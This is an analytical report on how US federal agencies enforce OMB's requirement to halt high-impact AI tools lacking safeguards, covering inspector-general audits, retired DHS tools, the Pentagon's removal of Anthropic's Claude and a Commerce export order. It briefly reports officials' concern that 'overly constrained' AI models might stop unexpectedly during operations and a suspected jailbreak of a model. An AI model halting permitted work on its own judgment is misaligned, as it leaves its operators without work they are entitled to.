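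DHS agreed with all of the findings, which covered 20 areas for improvement, according to Nextgov/FCW's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025). The recommendations described in the press concern strategy, staff training, privacy reviews and tracking AI uses. None would have made DHS switch off a tool, including those it had failed to report, and the coverage mentions no shutdown.

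Reporting a missing tool late was not in itself a reason for DHS to halt it, because the tool could still have had every safeguard in place. The inspectors also published their findings just after the first deadline, before Vought issued his memo.

### Why inspectors asked for plans

Of the inspectors general, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) came closest to recommending that an agency stop using AI. In November 2024, its report *Governance Efforts Should Be Accelerated* recommended that the IRS search its network traffic for visits to outside generative AI sites and restrict further access. The recommendation was still open a year later. TIGTA wanted to prevent staff from revealing sensitive information to those sites, not to enforce OMB's safeguards, so the recommendation would not count as a use of the halt requirement even if the IRS carried it out.

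In that case, the danger was specific, and the IRS could reduce it by changing its network rules. The later inspections were more complicated. At Agriculture, the inspectors didn't know which of the sampled tools were high-impact, and at SBA the managers disputed that label. At VA, a sudden halt could have disrupted the work of clinicians who relied on the chatbots, and the inspectors finished collecting evidence before the deadline.

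Inspectors also tend to recommend fixing the cause of a problem. If an agency has no process for classifying its AI, switching off one tool won't prevent the same mistake with the next. One could also argue that nobody needs to recommend a halt, because OMB already requires one.

But an agency can take a year to carry out a plan to build a process, and the tools may keep running in the meantime. Vought's memo has no extensions, yet the IRS continued to use high-impact tools while promising to finish assessing them later. OMB's rule still applies after an inspector accepts such a plan, but the agency may feel less pressure to obey it once it has an agreed date for doing the work.

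To close the recommendations, Agriculture's technology office must send the department's chief financial officer copies of its new template, regulation, checklist and procedures. It does not have to show that any noncompliant tool is off, or that the 73 uses now have security approval. The inspectors could have asked for a dated list of every high-impact use, with the signed assessment for each or the date staff stopped using it. They could then have checked whether the department followed the halt requirement, without having to choose which tools to stop.

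### The pending audit at Health and Human Services

On July 2, 2026, the inspector general at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced an audit of the department's AI governance. The auditors plan to determine whether HHS has set up governance of AI development and use that meets federal and departmental requirements, according to the inspector general's *Audit of HHS Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The timeline published with the announcement contained no findings.

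HHS is a good test of how agencies classify their AI, because it labelled only two of its 447 uses high-impact in 2025. The auditors could repeat what the inspectors did at Agriculture, choosing uses that seem likely to affect people's health or benefits and asking for the reasoning behind each label. If they review only policies and committees, they may learn whether HHS has a procedure for stopping a noncompliant tool, but not whether HHS has ever used that procedure.

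## Systems that were withdrawn, and why

Neither GAO nor any inspector general has confirmed that an agency switched off an AI system because it lacked OMB's safeguards. In April 2026, Labor, State and Veterans Affairs reported that they had withdrawn systems but gave few details. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) listed four tools it had retired since January, but FedScoop, which compared the department's inventories, reports no official reason for any of them.

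### The Hurricane Score

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using the Hurricane Score in February 2019. The tool rated people in the Alternatives to Detention programme from one to five on how likely they were to "abscond", or stop checking in with ICE and disappear. The programme lets some immigrants live in the community while their cases are pending. In exchange, ICE tracks them with GPS devices or a phone app that uses face matching and location data. Parvini, Burke and Bedayn (2024) reported in *Biden administration surveillance and AI tools for tracking and ranking immigrants* that the programme had nearly 200,000 participants in late 2024.

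The score was based on how many violations a person had, how long they had been in the programme and whether they had a travel document. ICE officers considered it along with other information about a case. Hysen, then the department's chief AI officer, said the score did not make or suggest decisions on detention, deportation or surveillance. Paromita Shah, who runs the immigrant rights group Just Futures Law, objected that people scored as flight risks are more likely to stay in detention, where it is harder to prepare a court case.

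The score may also have reinforced itself. Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, writes that it took account of how closely ICE was already monitoring someone. If an officer gave a woman a GPS tracker as a precaution, for example, the tracker could raise her score from three to four. At her next review, the officer might then keep her on the tracker because of the higher score, even though she had done nothing wrong. The bias test DHS ran in 2024 would probably have missed this, because the score could be too high for everyone with a tracker and still treat men and women alike.

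ICE retired the tool sometime between late January 2026 and July, when the department updated its inventory. The April deadline falls within that period. The tool also met the first two conditions for enforcement, since ICE was using it and had labelled it high-impact.

The third condition, a missing safeguard, is doubtful. In December 2024, Hysen concluded that the score met every requirement of the Biden memo, which had more requirements than Vought's. The score was therefore better placed than most tools to meet Vought's requirements by the deadline 16 months later, though it could have fallen out of compliance since Hysen's review, for example if ICE had stopped monitoring it.

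Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings gave FedScoop a different explanation, guessing that the score "didn't actually help them in the way that they intended". Outside criticism is another possible reason. More than 100 civil society groups urged OMB in November 2024 to hold DHS to the rules. In a separate letter, the Office of Rep. Grijalva (2024) asked the department to suspend or cancel such AI until it had proper guidelines, naming the Hurricane Score as an example. DHS kept the score for more than a year after both letters, so this criticism alone probably didn't end it.

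Neither FedScoop nor Mackler names a replacement for the Hurricane Score. Officers can presumably still read the case information that went into it. As of 2024, ICE also had the Risk Classification Assessment, which estimates how likely someone is to flee after an immigration arrest and makes recommendations for some detention decisions. Hysen decided that this system wasn't AI because it only automates rules that people wrote. If ICE replaced the Hurricane Score with a similar points system, it could argue that OMB's safeguards did not apply and leave the new system out of the inventory.

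### The résumé screener

Of the four, ICE's résumé screening tool is the most likely case of enforcement. ICE started using it in January 2026 and labelled it high-impact, but had not yet finished testing it or identified its potential impacts. The tool therefore met the first three conditions in January. If that work was still unfinished on April 3, ICE had to stop using the tool. It had stopped by July.

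But ICE may have had another reason to drop it. The Independent's *AI error pushed new ICE agents into the field without proper training* describes an NBC News report about a tool that ICE used in autumn 2025 to find recruits with law enforcement experience. Experienced recruits needed only four weeks of online training, while the others needed an eight-week course in person. According to Gizmodo, the tool classified anyone whose résumé contained the word "officer" as experienced, including compliance officers and people who wrote that they wanted to become ICE officers. ICE then sent some of the misclassified recruits to field offices without proper training.

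The résumé-screening tool that made this mistake may not be the one ICE later retired, which DHS says it first deployed in January 2026. ICE might still have stopped screening résumés with AI because the mistake was embarrassing, or because it had hired enough people and no longer needed the tool. Testing before deployment could have caught such a simple error.

It is also uncertain whether ICE will keep résumé screening switched off. In August, the Office of Personnel Management advised agencies that such tools are generally not high-impact. ICE could follow that advice and introduce a similar tool without the safeguards.

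### Other retirements at Homeland Security

DHS classified FLIR 280 HD, the Coast Guard's tool for spotting people in the water, as high-impact but listed it as a pilot. If the pilot exemption was valid, the Coast Guard had no duty to stop using the tool. If the exemption wasn't valid, which is plausible given that the trial began in September 2024, the tool needed all the safeguards by April 3.

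It isn't clear what the Coast Guard switched off, either. ASDNews' *Teledyne FLIR Defense Receives $48.7M Contract for Long-Range Imaging Systems for USCG* (2022) describes an order for Coast Guard ships that included a camera system with a similar name, the SeaFLIR 280-HD. If the AI tool ran on those cameras, crews may still be using them without the AI, which the halt requirement would allow.

The fourth retired system was a tool for writing source code at Customs and Border Protection (CBP). Its retirement clearly wasn't enforcement, because DHS had labelled the tool "not high-impact" and listed it as "pre-deployment".

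DHS did explain an earlier withdrawal, saying that CBP would drop the search tool Fivecast ONYX because of the budget. Without that explanation, the withdrawal would look like a clear case of enforcement, because the tool was covered by the rules, lacked safeguards, and disappeared in the year its extension was due to expire. The résumé screener's record looks much the same, which is a good reason not to guess at ICE's motive.

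DHS had reportedly shut down the fraud tool Asylum Text Analytics by the end of 2024, but Mackler, writing in August 2026, lists it among the systems already operating. She may have relied on older records, since she cites documents that immigrant rights groups obtained through a lawsuit. Alternatively, DHS may have restarted the tool or never fully stopped using it.

The table applies the five conditions to the tools that DHS retired or said it would retire.

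| Tool | In use | Covered by the rule | Safeguard missing | Stopped for that reason | Stayed off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane Score | Yes | Yes | Unknown; compliant in 2024, according to DHS | No reason known | No return reported |
| Résumé screener | Yes | Yes | Yes, in January 2026 | No reason known | No return reported |
| FLIR 280 HD | Yes, as a pilot | Only if the pilot exemption was invalid | Unknown | No reason known | No return reported |
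| CBP coding tool | No | No | None required | No | No return reported |
| Fivecast ONYX | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an extension | No, DHS cited its budget | Unknown |

DHS had 51 active high-impact uses in January and retired three of them by July, which ordinary turnover could explain. Agencies across the government retired 14 percent of their deployed systems between the 2024 and 2025 inventories, about a year apart. At that rate, DHS would retire three or four of its 51 in six months. The comparison is rough because the 51 include tools that DHS had not fully deployed, but it means the number of retirements is not evidence of enforcement.

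These cases also come from a single department, which published a mid-year update. Most other agencies won't have to list the tools they retired in 2026 until their next annual inventories. Even if all three high-impact retirements were real halts, they would be little evidence of what the rest of the government does.

### The directive to remove Anthropic's products

In 2026, for reasons unrelated to OMB's safeguards, the government also ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the company refused on February 26 to drop those limits, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

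The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk" and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. In March, Hegseth issued formal designations under two laws. On March 6, his department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by September 2.

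On the day of Trump's order, GSA announced that it was removing Anthropic from its AI platform and from a major contract catalogue. According to FedScoop's *District court temporarily blocks Anthropic ban, supply-chain risk designation*, Anthropic knew by late March of six agencies that had ended their contracts or stopped using its technology. Ten more still had contracts or used the company's tools through other suppliers. Claude appeared 25 times in the 2025 inventory, mostly in entries from the State Department and the Department of Health and Human Services, according to GovExec.

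On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the president's directive and one of Hegseth's two designations. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) barred agencies from acting on the directive but left them free to switch to other AI companies by lawful means. GSA then restored Anthropic's products.

Lin struck down the same designation in August. She noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a risk, and found this inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Her final order permanently blocks the measures but lets the Pentagon stop using Claude, according to Popular AI's *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (2026).

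An appeals court in Washington refused to pause Hegseth's other designation in April and upheld it on September 25 by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail.

The Pentagon kept removing Claude while the courts considered the case. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that by June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements. 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, cites a BBC report of October 5 that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. The removal took about a month longer than the 180-day limit because several systems contained Claude. One was Maven, a data platform run by Palantir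 that helps the military sort and analyse intelligence.

The government stopped these uses because Anthropic had put more limits on its AI than the Pentagon wanted. It was not enforcing the halt requirement, although some of the uses may have lacked OMB's safeguards.

### The export control order

On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order applied even to the company's foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Officials believed someone had found a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its built-in restrictions.

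Anthropic responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all its customers, including Americans, while its other models kept working, according to The Standing's *Commerce Department forces Anthropic to disable two AI models* (2026). Anthropic probably had no quick way to tell which users were foreign. Any federal office that used either model presumably also lost it, although Lutnick's order was not addressed to agencies.

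In late June, the government let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to some "trusted" US organisations (Aaj TV, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic had restored global access to Fable 5 by the next day (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that it was not immediately clear what had persuaded officials to lift the controls.

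Lutnick's order responded to a possible weakness in the models, which made it closer in purpose to OMB's rule than the dispute over Claude was. But the order did not depend on whether any agency had tested a model or assessed its effects.

### What differed between the orders

| | Halt requirement | Removal of Anthropic's products | Export control order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave the order | OMB's director | The president and the defense secretary | The commerce secretary |
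| Legal force | A White House memo | A judge blocked the government-wide ban; an appeals court upheld one Pentagon designation | A licence requirement under export control law |
| Target | Any high-impact use without the safeguards | One named company | Two named groups of models |
| Who had to act | The agency using the tool | Agencies and military contractors | Anthropic |
| Substitute | Human work, or another AI tool with the safeguards | Other companies' models | Anthropic's other models |
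| Time taken to stop | No confirmed halt | GSA acted the same day; the Pentagon took about seven months | Anthropic acted the same day |

The three orders differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most, but they do make some explanations less convincing. One is that agencies comply when an order has more legal force. GSA obeyed the president's directive within hours, though a judge blocked it a month later. By contrast, the Internal Revenue Service was still using high-impact tools with unfinished impact assessments almost six months after OMB's deadline.

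An order to stop using an AI system is probably easier to carry out when it names the system. GSA didn't have to work out whether Claude was high-impact or whether anyone had finished an impact assessment. Under OMB's rule, an agency has to answer both questions before it knows it must stop using a tool, and its own staff may have chosen that tool and rely on it. Lutnick's order was even easier to carry out, because Anthropic controlled access to its models and could cut everyone off at once.

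Some agencies acted slowly even though the target was named. GSA mainly had to remove products from a platform and a catalogue. After almost a month, 10 of the 16 agencies that Anthropic counted still had contracts or used its technology through other companies.

The removal of Claude is also a poor guide to how agencies would carry out a halt, because the Pentagon could replace it with another company's model and keep using AI for the same work. Under OMB's rule, a benefits agency that replaced the model behind its fraud score would still have to test the new model and complete an impact assessment, or have staff review the claims without it.

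## What makes a system in use hard to switch off

An agency that switches off an AI tool must do the tool's work another way or leave it undone, and it may no longer have the staff or the procedure it used before the tool. It may also need a vendor's help, and the official who would order the shutdown may be the one who wanted the tool. These difficulties matter only for tools that lacked safeguards after the deadline, such as those the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was still assessing in September 2026.

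### Dependence on the tool

Suppose the benefits agency with the fraud score receives 10,000 claims a month, and the score flags 300 for staff to check. At ten minutes a claim, the checks take 50 hours. If the agency turns off the score and staff check every claim, the checks take about 1,670 hours, a month's work for ten or eleven people. The agency could instead check a random sample and accept more fraud, but it can't go back to checking every claim unless it still has those ten or eleven people.

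Many agencies have lost staff. Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, said the government no longer had the resources to keep a person involved in AI tasks (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*). He was talking about AI agents and IT work in general, not about a tool that decides benefits, and he would let agents run alone only with minimal privileges and on well-protected networks. At the same event, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection favoured keeping people involved.

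The remark is one official's opinion, but it points to a real difficulty. Vought's memo requires an agency to stop using a high-impact tool that lacks suitable human oversight, but an agency that can't spare two people to supervise the fraud score is unlikely to have ten to replace it.

Staff losses also slow the safeguards. Brookings found that since the start of 2025 the government had advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise. Many of the specialists the government hired in 2024 were probably still on probation when the cuts began, which made them easier to dismiss, though nobody knows how many left. But staff shortages can also stop AI projects, as happened at the IRS.

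Agencies depend on some tools much more than others. A State Department official said at the same event that the department's chatbot saves people about two hours a week on average. Losing it would be annoying, but the department could still do its work. A tool is even easier to drop before anyone relies on it. In January 2023, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) gave up SoKat, which searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts. VA officials told GAO that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. VA had never put SoKat into production and still had the other tools.

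The best evidence that dependence on a tool affects enforcement comes from 2024. Before deciding on an extension, OMB considered whether forcing a tool offline would interrupt critical work. It is mostly conjecture that dependence affected enforcement in 2026. No agency that replied to FedScoop in April said it had kept a noncompliant tool because the work would stop without it.

### Contracts with vendors

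Contractors were involved in 72 percent of the deployed AI uses whose origins are known, according to Brookings. Their involvement ranged from selling a finished product to helping agency staff build one. Agencies built the rest themselves. Most entries in the 2025 inventory don't give an origin, so contractors' true share could be quite different.

Contracts rarely force an agency to keep using a tool. The government can normally end a federal contract early for its own convenience, though it may have to pay for work already done. An agency can also leave a licence unused. A more common difficulty is that the agency needs the vendor's help to complete the safeguards, as the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) did in 2024 when it lacked information about training data and accuracy.

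GAO found several contracts that gave agencies little hold over their vendors. For its April 2026 review of 13 AI purchases, it examined 44 contracts and other agreements at four agencies:

- The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to buy a tool that helps communities plan for disasters, because a new one would have taken too long. The existing contract limited the terms it could add, so it couldn't require the vendor to test the tool after the purchase.
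- FEMA did not obtain certain data rights for a second tool, which assesses storm damage from aerial images. It then couldn't share the results with state and federal partners.
- The Defense Department first funded Maven, its image analysis programme, without well-defined requirements. Officials later found that they couldn't hold vendors to weekly deliverables.
- GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that GSA had not asked for.

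The chatbot is probably harmless, but it shows how an agency can acquire AI without negotiating any terms for it. If a vendor added a high-impact feature in the same way, the agency might have no contractual right to the test results it needed for an impact assessment.

GAO chose the 13 purchases to cover a wide range, so they can't show how common these problems are. GAO did not report that any of the problems led an agency to break the halt requirement.

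Agencies can ask for much more. OMB's April 2025 companion memo on buying AI, M-25-22, tells agencies to settle in the contract who owns the data and how to avoid being locked in to one vendor. It also tells them to test a product before they buy it, keep evaluating it afterwards, and use data the vendor can't see for independent evaluations. If a system is likely to have a high-impact use, the agency should tell vendors early what documents they will have to supply.

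All 44 agreements GAO reviewed are older than that memo, and the latest is from February 2025. They show what agencies accepted before the memo, and newer contracts may be better. But an agency with a poor contract can't necessarily replace it quickly. VA leaders told GAO that an ordinary federal contract can take two years to award.

GSA has since made language models easier to switch off. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that a new GSA clause lets the government suspend its use of a model "at any time". The June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed performance problems. Under the final wording, an agency could also suspend a model because the agency hadn't finished its impact assessment. The clause overrides conflicting terms in the vendor's agreements, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *GSA Releases Final Language of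 AI Contract Clause*.

The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, more than six months after OMB's deadline. It covers only products in which a language model is a material feature, so it wouldn't normally apply to a face-matching app or a statistical risk score. Existing contracts don't change unless the contracting officer decides to add the clause.

Stopping also costs money. If the government ends an order because the vendor broke its terms, the vendor is liable for decommissioning costs only up to 25 percent of the order's value, or $100,000 on a $400,000 order. If the agency stopped because it had not finished its own paperwork, the vendor would not be at fault and the agency would probably pay the whole cost.

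Vendors also worry about contracts ending suddenly. In comments on the earlier draft, a technology trade group objected that undefined evaluations and decommissioning costs would make government contracts look unstable and deter small businesses (ACT, 2026). If that happened, agencies would have fewer replacements to choose from when they needed to switch a tool off.

The contract evidence explains missing safeguards better than missing shutdowns. DHS officials told GAO in February 2026 that FEMA had retired both of its tools, although GAO had found that FEMA had recently chosen to keep using the damage assessment vendor for another 12 months. GAO gives no reason for either retirement. Officials may not have recorded one, because none of the four agencies required staff to document lessons from AI purchases, including discontinued ones. All four agreed to start doing so. If they record why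 they stopped using each tool, auditors could check whether a missing safeguard was ever the reason.

### Officials who both promote and police AI

Vought tells each chief AI officer to promote AI adoption and to oversee compliance with the safeguards. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on his memo describes the officers as "change agents and AI advocates, rather than overseeing layers of bureaucracy", but also makes them responsible for reducing the risks of higher-impact AI. An agency may give the job to its chief information officer, who may have bought the AI system in question.

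A similar conflict exists lower down. The memo encourages agencies to let the person accountable for a programme's results accept the risk of its AI. A good argument for this is that the manager of a fraud programme knows the harm done by missing fraud and by holding an honest person's payment, and will take the blame for both. But the manager also has the most to lose if the agency turns off the fraud score.

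The memo provides two internal checks but doesn't explicitly give either the power to stop a tool. The independent reviewer's comments on an impact assessment go to the person accepting the risk, who can sign anyway. Large agencies must also have an AI board that includes privacy, civil rights and legal staff, but its vice-chair is the chief AI officer.

OMB has also combined the two duties. In 2025, it made Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, the government's chief AI officer as well. MeriTalk expected him to play a central part in carrying out Trump's plan to expand AI while also overseeing technology policy and spending. He was due to leave both posts at the end of August 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August*). *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) describes a wider shift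 from the Biden administration, which set up the council of chief AI officers to coordinate governance, to the Trump administration, which has concentrated on faster adoption.

Outsiders can't always tell who an agency's chief AI officer is. The Biden administration published a list of these officers, but it was no longer public when FedScoop tried to compile a new one in 2025. FedScoop could identify 17 of the roughly two dozen members of the chief AI officers' council.

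The conflict is plain in the memo, but its effect on any particular tool is harder to prove. The best evidence that priorities matter is that Agriculture's inspectors blamed a process that put AI adoption ahead of controls. But Young's memo also gave chief AI officers both duties, and DHS's officer still made Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) test its Hurricane Score under threat of a shutdown. An official with both duties can evidently enforce the rule if superiors want it enforced.

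In interviews by Brookings, current and former technologists at eight agencies described a cautious culture in which new projects needed a supportive supervisor, and some said that White House directives gave them cover to experiment. An official who wants to switch off a popular tool plausibly needs the same kind of cover, but the interviewees were describing how AI projects start, so the interviews don't test this.

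### What can happen to an agency that doesn't stop

Vought's memo names no penalty for running a noncompliant system. OMB does have one from an older law, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 40—Public Buildings, Property, and Works*. Since 1996, the law has let OMB's director take "any action that the Director considers appropriate" to hold an agency head accountable for managing information technology. The director may:

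- recommend a smaller technology budget for the agency when the president sends the budget to Congress;
- reduce the agency's apportionments, the portions in which OMB releases money that Congress has already approved;
- use other controls to restrict the agency's technology funds;
- appoint an outside agent to handle the agency's technology contracts.

The law doesn't mention AI, but it covers investments in information technology, which should include nearly every tool in the inventory. OMB could, for example, withhold funding for the fraud score until the agency finished its impact assessment.

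OMB has reasons to be careful with this power. Cutting a whole technology budget could take money from the people completing the safeguards and damage services that have nothing to do with AI. It may also conflict with Congress's decisions about spending. The advocacy group Protect Democracy warns in *Flagging anomalous apportionments* that some uses of apportionment risk delaying or preventing spending that Congress has directed.

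Congress now requires OMB to publish its apportionments, so a cut made this way would leave a public record, though the record might not name the AI tool. No published audit, inspection or press account describes OMB using any of these powers over a noncompliant AI system. OMB may have pressed agencies in private. Vought's memo allows for periodic "accountability reviews", where officials could settle a problem without announcing it.

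| Who could act | What they could do | What they are known to have done about AI safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OMB | Demand records, recommend budget cuts or restrict technology funds | Collected inventories and granted extensions; no known penalty |
| Congress | Hold hearings, request audits, put conditions on funding or write the halt requirement into law | Members requested audits, and some asked DHS to suspend particular tools |
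| Courts | Order an agency to stop a use that breaks the Constitution or a statute | No known order to stop an AI use for lacking OMB's safeguards |
| GAO and inspectors general | Investigate, publish and recommend | Mostly recommended better records and procedures |
| Agency heads | Order staff to stop using a tool and discipline those who refuse | Labor, NASA and VA reported removing or reclassifying uses, with few details |

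Congress probably has the strongest tool, because it could bar an agency from spending money on high-impact AI that lacks an impact assessment. An agency that spent the money anyway would be violating the law as well as a White House memo. The House bill on the Small Business Administration would do much less, since it concerns how the agency reports its AI.

Members of the public would struggle to get a system switched off through the courts, because the memo gives them no rights to enforce. Suppose the agency wrongly holds a claimant's payment for three months because of the fraud score. She can appeal the decision, and may be able to sue if the agency broke a benefits law or denied her a fair hearing. But a judge who ruled for her could order the agency to reconsider her claim and let it keep using the score for everyone else. In the dispute over Anthropic, judges considered almost the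 opposite question, whether the government was allowed to stop using a company's AI.

The lack of any known penalty is fairly well established, but its effect on agencies' behaviour is not. Officials follow many rules that carry no fine, and some agencies did substantial work before the April deadline. The lack of a penalty most plausibly influenced agencies that knew they were late, since they could compare what they would certainly lose by stopping a tool with a penalty that OMB had never been seen to impose.

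### The case against abrupt halts

Switching off a system to obey the rule could sometimes hurt the people the rule is supposed to protect. VA uses Persyst, one of the purchases GAO reviewed, to help detect seizures. GAO did not report that Persyst lacked a safeguard. But suppose VA had to switch off a similar tool on April 3, even though it worked well, because a reviewer had not finished commenting on the impact assessment. Staff might then notice a seizure later, or miss it. Another VA tool helps staff assess claims for veterans' benefits, and turning it off could delay payments to people who need them.

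The memo allows for some of this. An agency must stop a tool "safely", which should give a hospital time to arrange other monitoring. The chief AI officer can also grant a waiver. Read literally, the grounds for a waiver cover harm from carrying out a safeguard, not harm from switching off the tool, but an officer could argue that the hospital can't meet a testing requirement without taking the software away from patients in the meantime.

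That broader reading would protect patients, but it would also make a tool easier to exempt the more an agency depended on it, even if the agency had created the dependence by introducing the tool before testing it. A waiver limited to one safeguard and a few months would be easier to defend than one that an officer renewed every year.

Vought also requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing high-impact AI that isn't performing adequately. A useful plan for the fraud score would name the staff who take over, the claims they check first and the date the agency expects to turn the score back on. With such a plan, the agency could stop the score without stopping payments. The Energy Department's 2024 compliance plan had no steps for an AI use that failed. If other agencies were as unprepared in 2026, some halts would have been abrupt mainly because nobody had planned for them.

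The argument that switching a system off would cause harm is also much weaker for some tools than for others. ICE had used its Mobile Fortify app for less than a year when the deadline arrived, so its officers had recently identified people without it. A halt might have slowed them down, but it would also have protected people from false matches by an app whose impact assessment ICE had not finished in January.

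Counting shutdowns may also understate the rule's effect, because the threat of a shutdown may produce most of its benefit. The best evidence is the bias test that ICE ran on the Hurricane Score to avoid a shutdown. VA's April update of its safeguard fields is weaker evidence, because VA may only have recorded work it had already done.

A threat of this kind works only if officials believe someone will carry it out. ICE had reason to believe it in 2024, because the chief AI officer's team was checking the score. In 2026, the IRS promised to finish its impact assessments in November, seven months late, and no press account describes an objection from its inspector general or OMB. Other agencies could reasonably conclude that they can also finish late and keep their tools running.
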